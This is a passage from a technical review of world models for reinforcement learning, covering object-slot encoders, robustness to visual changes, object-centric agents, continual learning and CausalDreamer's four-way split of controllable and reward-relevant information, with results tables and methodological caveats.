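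They measured slot quality in two ways, both comparing the slots' masks with the true outlines. The foreground adjusted Rand index (FG-ARI) measures how well the slots agree with the true outlines on which pairs of object pixels belong together, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Mean best overlap (mBO) takes the best-fitting mask for each object and divides the area the mask and object share by the total area they cover.

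If a slot covers all 100 pixels of a block and another 100 pixels of background, the overlap score for that block is 100/200 = 0.5, but FG-ARI can still be 1 because it ignores the background. Nazirjonov and colleagues applied both measures to whole video clips, so a slot that switched between objects also lowered both scores.

Slot quality was varied by saving the SlotContrast encoder at several points in its training. Each saved version had its own world model of the same design, and the planner stayed the same. Across these versions, success on PushT correlated with both FG-ARI (0.96) and mBO (0.94). Once the slots were good, improving them further made little difference to success.

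The correlation does not prove that separating objects caused the improvement. The later versions had trained for longer, so their slots may also have described the block's position and angle more accurately. Träuble and colleagues had the same difficulty separating the effects of disentanglement and informativeness. A similar adjustment would be possible here by measuring how well a small network recovers the block's pose from each version's slots.

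On OGBench-Cube, in which a simulated arm moves a cube to a goal position, success levelled off much earlier. Both quality scores mostly reflect the large, easily segmented arm and are hardly affected by the small cube, whose position determines success. The task also leaves less room for improvement, because random actions succeed 48% of the time, compared with 2% on PushT. The cube only has to end up within 4 centimetres of its goal, wherever the arm is.

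### Why hidden slots helped only weak encoders

C-JEPA has another aid besides hidden slots. It receives the exact position of the agent's own body, in this case the disc. Nazirjonov and colleagues tested both aids with well-separated slots from SlotContrast and poorly separated ones from VideoSAUR. The table gives success rates on PushT in per cent:

| Slots | Body position given? | None hidden | One hidden | Two hidden |
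|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | No | 84.7 | 72.0 | 34.0 |
| SlotContrast | Yes | 85.3 | 82.7 | 82.7 |
| VideoSAUR | No | 74.7 | 52.0 | 49.3 |
| VideoSAUR | Yes | 73.3 | 85.3 | 83.3 |

Without either aid, SlotContrast scored ten percentage points higher than VideoSAUR and about the same as VideoSAUR with both aids. Each figure averages three runs of 50 goals, so the difference between 84.7% and 85.3% is one attempt in 150.

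Body position added almost nothing to SlotContrast because the disc already had its own slot. Hiding slots without giving the body position made both encoders worse. A likely reason is that the block and the background often do not reveal where the disc is, so the model cannot infer its location without the body position. Hiding a poor slot may have taught the model to use the body position instead, because it was more reliable. Nazirjonov and colleagues suspect that C-JEPA's gain came from this shortcut and not from learning how objects interact.

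However, PushT is a weak test of interactions because it has only one object to push. Hiding slots could still help in scenes like CLEVRER's, where several objects collide.

### Changed colours, cameras and shapes

Earlier studies of object-slot world models had mostly tested planning under the conditions of training. Nazirjonov and colleagues trained each model on one version of the scene and then changed one property at a time:

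| Change | SlotContrast-WM | DINO-WM | LeWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT: colours of the disc and other objects | Highest success | Moderate drop | Severe drop |
| PushT: background colour | Clear drop | Clear drop | Largest drop |
| PushT: shape of the disc or block | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| OGBench-Cube: cube or arm colour, cube size | Little change | Little change | Fairly small drop |
| OGBench-Cube: floor colour, camera angle, lighting | Little change | Little change | Clear drop, sometimes to near chance |

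DINO-WM has no slots but was nearly as robust as SlotContrast-WM. Both use a frozen vision network pretrained on a wide variety of images. LeWM's encoder was trained only on the task, where, for example, the floor was always the same colour. Nazirjonov and colleagues conclude that the pretrained features were probably the main source of robustness, which fits Chun and colleagues' results for robot policies.

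The comparison is inconclusive because LeWM also differs in compressing the whole image into one vector. A single-vector model built on frozen DINO features would show how much that compression hurts performance, and a slot model trained from scratch would show how well slots work without pretraining. SlotContrast-WM's small lead over DINO-WM may not come from its slots, since it used the newer DINOv3 features rather than DINOv2.

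Changing an object's shape also changes how it moves. An L-shaped block turns differently from a T when the disc pushes it at the same point, so a world model trained on the T can predict the wrong result even if the encoder represents the new shape correctly. The experiment cannot show whether the encoder failed as well. It also did not test additional movable objects, where separate slots should help most.

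### Sample efficiency in other object-centric agents

Other researchers have used object-centric world models mainly to learn from less experience. Zhang, Jelley and colleagues (2025) introduced OC-STORM in *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. Mosbach, Ewertz and colleagues (2024) introduced SOLD in the paper of that name, and Feng, Lippe and Magliacane (2025) introduced FIOC-WM in *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*. Later studies ran the other three agents in the table on the object-slot benchmark. STICA is from Nishimoto and Matsubara, and ObjectZero and COMET are from the two studies by Vakhitov and colleagues.

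| Agent | Tasks | Compared with | Result | Source of the object encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC-STORM | 26 Atari games | STORM, the same agent without objects | Mean score 134.8% of human level, against 114.2% | Pretrained segmentation network and a few labelled frames |
| SOLD | Simulated robot tasks that involve relations between objects | DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 | Better across a range of tasks | No labels, but pre-trained on separate data |
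| STICA | Eight first-person tasks in Safety Gym | DreamerV3 | Average return 12.4, against 10.2 | Trained with the agent, without labels |
| FIOC-WM | New combinations of skills in a simulated kitchen | EIT | 73% success, against 65% | Slots on pretrained DINOv2 or R3M features |
| ObjectZero | Reaching an object, lifting a block | EfficientZeroV2 | About equal | SLATE or DINOSAUR, pre-trained on images from random actions |
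| COMET | Eight games and robot tasks | UniZero | Higher average score early in training | SLATE, DINOSAUR or SlotContrast, pre-trained on similar images |

DreamerV3, TD-MPC2, EfficientZeroV2 and UniZero are agents with world models but no slots.

OC-STORM gives the most direct comparison because it adds object vectors to an existing agent and keeps the agent's image input. Ordinary world models learn partly by reconstructing images, so they can miss small objects, as DARLA's first encoder did. In the 13 games where the segmentation network reliably found every important object, the mean score rose from 147.7% to 186.2% of human level. In the other 13, it rose only from 80.8% to 83.4%. The median over all games barely changed, from 42.5% to 43.8%.

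A world model can reach such scores without object input. DIAMOND, which generates detailed images, averaged 145.9%, although it needed about 15 times as much computing time as OC-STORM. In Hollow Knight, a modern game with much busier images, OC-STORM won 48% of its fights against one boss, compared with 5% for STORM. Against another boss, OC-STORM won less often than STORM (55% compared with 70%) but had a higher average score.

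OC-STORM was limited to 100,000 frames of experience per game, but that limit doesn't count what it gained from its segmentation network and from people marking the important objects. Pre-training without labels also takes extra data. For two of its robot tasks, COMET's encoder learned from 300,000 images, while the agent itself was limited to 500,000 steps. UniZero used no such images, so COMET's early lead would shrink or disappear if they counted as experience.

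STICA is the exception, because it learns its slots from the agent's own experience. It beat DreamerV3 on most of the eight tasks but did clearly worse on one of the simplest, with a return of 13.6 against DreamerV3's 19.1.

Vakhitov and colleagues attribute COMET's moderate results on lifting a block and pushing a cube to poor slots: the encoder sometimes put the cube and the background in the same slot. This is broadly consistent with Nazirjonov and colleagues' results. OCDreamer, another slot-based agent, did better on those tasks, so some designs tolerate poor slots better than others.

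### Separating attributes inside each slot

FIOC-WM goes further than the other agents by dividing each slot into properties that stay constant, such as colour, and properties that change, such as position. A penalty discourages the constant part from changing between frames. Leaving out random noise, the model assumes that the changing part dᵢ of object i develops as

dᵢ at the next step = f(dᵢ, cᵢ, a) + Σⱼ g(dᵢ, dⱼ, cⱼ)

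Here cᵢ is the constant part, a is the action, and the sum covers only the objects j that are interacting with object i at that moment. The agent also has a high-level policy that chooses which objects should interact next, such as the arm and the kettle, and a low-level policy that carries out the movement.

Feng and colleagues removed these components one at a time on tasks from LIBERO:

| Version | Success on single tasks | Success on new combinations |
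|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Without separate constant and changing parts | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| With every object always interacting | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Without the two-level policy | 0.58 | 0.42 |

Separating attributes helped slightly, but knowing which objects interact and dividing the task into stages helped far more. The cube-moving agent of Haramati, Qi and colleagues also improved most when it divided its task into stages. FIOC-WM did not do best on every test. In a task that combined pushing and switching, with objects that had unfamiliar attributes, it succeeded 91% of the time and TD-MPC2 succeeded 95%.

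### Reusing parts of a world model on later tasks

If a world model consists of separate parts, an agent might keep the useful ones when it moves on to a new task. *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks* (Zhou, Watson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six sequences of simulated robot tasks, each ending with a task that combines the earlier ones. In one sequence, the robot learns to pick up and place a cube, then to open a drawer, and finally to open the drawer and put the cube inside.

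The modular model, PWM, divides its predictions among several small networks called experts. Each expert predicts how the whole scene changes, so the experts are not object slots. For every new task, Zhou and colleagues added three experts and froze the old ones. Another network learned how much weight to give each expert. They compared PWM with TD-MPC2, its closest counterpart without experts.

| World model | Forgetting of earlier tasks (lower is better) | Head start on the final task (higher is better) |
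|---|---|---|
| PWM | 3.85 | 36.18 |
| TD-MPC2 | 34.97 | 38.11 |

The head start measures how much faster the agent learned the final task than an agent starting from scratch. PWM forgot far less, but its modules did not make it learn the combined task faster. Unlike TD-MPC2, it also gained new capacity with every task.

Even the reduction in forgetting depended on a frozen encoder pretrained on demonstrations of all the tasks, including the final ones. Both models used this encoder, and without it PWM did no better than TD-MPC2. Keeping an expert fixed helps little if the encoder keeps changing the representation it receives.

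PWM reused its old experts. In a sequence of tasks about moving cubes between coloured bins, it performed almost as well on the final task with the old experts alone as with all of them, while the new experts alone did poorly. However, PWM uses one fixed mixture of experts for each task, so it cannot rely on the drawer experts first and the cube experts afterwards. This may explain why its weights did not match the structure of tasks with several stages.

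TD-MPC2 had more trouble when the final task combined familiar appearances than when it combined familiar movements. Without the special encoder, and averaged over four ways of training on successive tasks, its head start was 16.8 for movements and −1.9 for appearances, where earlier training had slightly slowed it down. DreamerV3's head starts were 21.6 for movements and 24.5 for appearances. Zhou and colleagues attribute DreamerV3's advantage to image reconstruction, which makes it retain details that the current task does not need. They suggest that general pretrained features, such as the DINOv2 features in DINO-WM, could provide the stable encoder that PWM lacks, but they have not tested this.

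## CausalDreamer: separating what actions control from what reward depends on

Zhou and colleagues found that a world model can learn later tasks faster if it keeps details that the current task doesn't need. But such details can also distract an agent while it learns. CausalDreamer, a world model from October 2026, is designed to keep these details in separate groups. It divides a scene by whether the agent's actions affect something and whether the reward depends on it, rather than by object or attribute. CausalDreamer planned better than the model it is based on, both on familiar tasks and on some altered ones, but the evidence that the division caused the improvement is weak.

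### Four kinds of information

Suppose a robot arm earns a reward for keeping its gripper close to a target that moves by itself. A television is playing in the background, and the arm casts a shadow.

| | Reward depends on it | Reward does not depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| **Actions affect it** | The arm | The arm's shadow |
| **Actions do not affect it** | The moving target | The television |

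The classification depends on the task, and features of a single object can fall into different categories. *Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced this four-way split and tested it on a simulated desk with a television playing videos. The robot had to press a button that turned the picture green. The greenness was controllable and relevant to the reward, while the content of the video was neither. An object slot for the television would contain both the greenness and the video content.

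### When an agent can ignore what it cannot control

Wang and colleagues proposed keeping only information that is both controllable and reward-relevant. Their example is a person who wants to let sunlight into a room. The weather affects how much light comes in, but the best action is always to open the curtain.

An agent can safely ignore an uncontrollable factor y if y doesn't influence the controllable part x and the reward is a sum, r(x) + r(y). Suppose opening the curtain adds 5 to the reward and sunshine adds 3. Opening the curtain then raises the reward from 3 to 8 on a sunny day and from 0 to 5 on a dull one. The gain is 5 either way, so the agent doesn't need to know the weather.

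The moving target is an exception to this rule. If the arm is at x and the target at y, the reward might be −(x − y)² = −x² + 2xy − y². The product 2xy makes the best position for the arm depend on the target. Wang and colleagues give traffic lights and the wind in sailing as similar exceptions. Their model can handle such cases only by storing the target together with the arm, even though the agent does not control the target.

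In *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023) argue that a policy needs every factor that affects the reward, directly or indirectly, whether or not the agent controls it. A driver, for example, has to respond to other cars, which may also respond to the driver. Their model, IFactor, therefore lets the four groups of factors influence one another. Liu, Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, IFactor recovers each group, although the factors inside a group may remain mixed.

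To separate the groups, Wang and colleagues made it cheaper to store information in the part of the model meant for noise. Their loss adds a reconstruction error to

α(KL_signal + β · KL_noise), with β at most 1

With α = 1 and β = 0.25, storing 4 nats of information about the television adds a penalty of 4 in the signal part and 1 in the noise part. The arm is harder to store in the noise part, because that part predicts its own future without receiving the agent's actions as input.

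On three simulated control tasks with videos in the background, CausalDreamer's average return was 598, compared with 228 for Dreamer, which has an undivided world model. Without distractions, CausalDreamer scored 801 and Dreamer 849, so the separation brought no clear benefit. These experiments used a simpler version of the method that has no separate group for things like the arm's shadow, because the full version took longer to train and sometimes did worse. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) later reported that the method's results varied widely and were only moderate with distractions.

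### Using a mask of the robot's body

Engineers usually know what their robot looks like, so they can use a simpler method to separate it from its surroundings. *Efficient RL via Disentangled Environment and Agent Representations* (Gmelin, Bahl and colleagues, 2023) introduced SEAR, which splits the encoder's output into two vectors. One is trained to predict a mask of the pixels the robot covers, and the other is trained to reconstruct the whole image. Both objectives are auxiliary losses, like those of TED and CMID.

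SEAR matched or beat the competing agents on most of 18 simulated tasks. Two ablations suggest that the split itself helped. Performance dropped when Gmelin and colleagues kept the mask loss but did not divide the vector, and when they instead gave the agent the mask as an extra input. SEAR also did well when they pre-trained it on ten tasks and fine-tuned it on others, but they could not tell whether its features transferred better or it learned each task better. It had no advantage when it learned 50 tasks together, and the team did not test it on a real robot.

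*DEAR* (Pore, Muradore and Dall'Alba, 2024) removed the image reconstruction and instead trained the agent and environment vectors to be perpendicular. This is a weak form of separation because perpendicular vectors can contain the same information. For example, if p is the arm's position, the vectors (p, 0) and (0, p) are always perpendicular, yet both contain p. In the ablation, the perpendicularity loss alone did no better than the basic agent, while the mask loss alone helped and the two together worked best. The researchers estimated that DEAR learned from at least 25% less experience than SEAR on three tasks with varied backgrounds, but they did not test it under unseen conditions.

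A body mask also doesn't match the four-way split, because the arm's shadow and a cube the arm is pushing respond to the agent's actions but aren't part of its body.

### Adding four groups to a pretrained model

*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) added the four groups to an existing world model. The original model, from *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026), has 350 million parameters and follows the design of Dreamer 4. Its tokenizer compresses each video frame into 4,096 numbers, and a transformer predicts these numbers for future frames from earlier frames and actions. The tokenizer learned only to reconstruct images, so nothing made it separate the arm from the television.

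Jha and colleagues trained CausalDreamer in two stages, using recordings of 200 tasks:

1. They froze the tokenizer and trained four small networks to re-encode its output v as four groups of 1,024 numbers. All four networks read the whole of v, but only the two for controllable information also receive the agent's last action.
2. They froze these networks and fine-tuned the transformer to predict the new groups instead of the tokenizer's output.

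The loss in the first stage is

‖Q(z₁, z₂, z₃, z₄) − v‖² + 0.1 · CE(h(z₁, z₂), r)

In the example, z₁ is meant to represent the arm, z₂ the target, z₃ the shadow and z₄ the television. The decoder Q must recover v from all four groups, so together they should keep everything the tokenizer kept. The network h must predict the reward r from z₁ and z₂ alone, and the cross-entropy CE is large when h gives the correct reward a low probability.

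This loss requires z₁ and z₂ to contain what determines the reward, but it does not stop them from also containing the television, since h could ignore it. It also does not keep the arm out of the "uncontrollable" groups, because v already shows where the arm moved. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the controllable groups capture the effects of actions.

The separation is weaker still during planning. The fine-tuned transformer uses the action to predict all four groups, and its reward predictor also takes all four as input. *CausalDreamer* suggests restricting both in future work. *Dueling World Models* (2026) builds a separation into the prediction formula by comparing the change predicted for each action with the average over actions. If the television changes a feature by 5 whatever the agent does, and three possible actions add −1, 0 or 1, the totals are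 4, 5 and 6. Subtracting their average of 5 leaves −1, 0 and 1, which are the effects of the actions alone.

### Clean, altered and new tasks

Jha and colleagues tested planning on 20 tasks. Ten were "clean" tasks from the training data, six were altered versions of clean tasks, and four took place in new environments. The planner searched for actions with the cross-entropy method, but ranked them by predicted reward rather than distance to a goal image. A score of 0 matches random actions and a score of 1 matches expert performance.

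| Tasks | Original model | CausalDreamer |
|---|---|---|
| Ten clean tasks | 0.175 | 0.199 |
| Six altered tasks | 0.246 | 0.307 |
| Four new environments | 0.028 | −0.055 |

CausalDreamer scored 14% higher on the clean tasks and 25% higher on the altered ones, but neither model did meaningfully better than random in the new environments. Both remained far below expert level. Both models averaged higher on the altered tasks than on the clean ones, but half of the altered tasks were mazes, where both did comparatively well, so the higher averages do not mean that the changes made planning easier.

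Much of CausalDreamer's improvement on clean tasks came from one task, in which a simulated finger spins an object. CausalDreamer scored 0.237 on this task, while the original model scored 0.067. Without it, the averages would be 0.195 and 0.187, a difference of 4%. Each model had 20 attempts per task, and Jha and colleagues did not test for statistical significance.

To check whether extra training alone could explain the gain, a control model was fine-tuned for the same amount but without the four groups. It scored 0.167 on the clean tasks. This is useful evidence, although the control had only ten attempts per task and has no results on the altered tasks, where the gain was larger. The comparison also doesn't show which part of the method mattered. A further test could keep the four re-encoding networks but give all of them the action and let h read all four groups.

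The results on the altered tasks varied with the type of change:

| Change | Original model | CausalDreamer |
|---|---|---|
| New background, catching a ball in a cup | 0.088 | 0.175 |
| New background, spinning an object | 0.087 | 0.316 |
| Banana to push instead of a cube | 0.005 | 0.222 |
| New maze 1 | 0.260 | 0.240 |
| New maze 2 | 0.388 | 0.363 |
| New maze 3 | 0.647 | 0.527 |

The gains with new backgrounds are consistent with the model having learned to separate irrelevant scenery. Jha and colleagues tested this more directly by replaying identical movements in front of two backgrounds and measuring which groups changed. In the two tasks, 79% and 74% of the change fell in the reward-irrelevant groups, compared with 44% and 46% in the corresponding parts of the tokenizer's output, so the model had partly separated the scenery. They did not run the reverse test of changing something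 relevant to the reward and checking that the other groups stayed the same.

The new mazes changed which route leads to the goal, so ignoring scenery would not help there. The failure in new environments is also unsurprising. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* traces world models' errors mainly to gaps in their training data. It reports that the original model can adapt to an unseen environment with as few as 50 real recordings, but Jha and colleagues did not allow any adaptation.

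### Other ways to separate motion

*DiLA*, released by Zhang, Lyu and colleagues in May 2026, learns from videos without action labels. It separates "structure" (where things are and how they move) from "content" (colours and textures). The model compares the structure of consecutive frames and summarises the change in a short vector called a latent action, which it uses to predict the next frame's structure. Because this vector has little room for visual detail, that detail tends to end up in the content part. When the researchers removed the latent actions, textures leaked into the structure part.

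For planning, they fine-tuned DiLA on robot recordings with known actions. Its overall success was 41.4% of what the same planner achieved with a perfect simulator, compared with 21.5% for AdaWorld, an earlier latent-action model. They did not repeat the planning test without the content part, so the disentanglement may not explain the lead. DiLA does not separate the motions of several objects, so its structure would include both the arm and the moving target.

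*Disentangling Visual Dynamics for World Model Planning* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) presents FactorWorld, which is closer to CausalDreamer. It separates the agent's motion from motion the agent does not cause. In each scene, the researchers combined four paths of the agent with four paths of the other objects, giving 16 videos. They trained the agent's part of the representation to stay the same when only the other objects moved differently. This is a stronger constraint than CausalDreamer's, but it requires a simulator that can replay a scene with one motion changed.

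In MiniGrid, a simple grid world, the success rate rose from 78.8% to 82.4% when the planner used the separated parts to correct predictions made from the full representation. The choice of planner mattered much more, as the cross-entropy method with the full representation succeeded only 13.6% of the time. In one driving simulator, FactorWorld's planner succeeded 99.3% of the time with or without the corrections. Shi and colleagues conclude that better disentanglement does not steadily raise success, and that making a representation ignore outside motion can remove information the agent needs.

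### Details that a later task needs

If the robot's next job is to switch off the television, an agent that has discarded information about the television must learn it from scratch. This is a serious objection to methods that plan with only part of the scene. *CF-JEPA* (2026), for example, plans with only the controllable part, so it would leave out even the moving target in the current task.

CausalDreamer partly answers the objection, since its four groups together must preserve the tokenizer's information. But the division may still be wrong for the new task, because the networks that form the groups receive no description of the task. They would divide the same image the same way whether the robot had to follow the target or switch off the television.

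*Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (Tamassia, De Smet and Marra, 2026) offers another reply. Its world model predicts rewards from a set of symbols that describe the scene, and separately learns to reconstruct images. It can adapt to a new reward without further experience if the same symbols are enough to define that reward. So someone would have to include the television among the symbols before the robot needed it.

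*Before We Adapt* (2026) says that how to learn separate factors without losing information needed for prediction "remains an open question". According to *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), it would help to show that an agent acts well sooner because of experience it gathered before any reward depended on that experience. For the robot arm, this would mean training with the television as a distraction and later rewarding the robot for switching the television off. The CausalDreamer experiments did not include such a test. The altered tasks kept the original goals, and the new environments changed the images, dynamics and rewards together.
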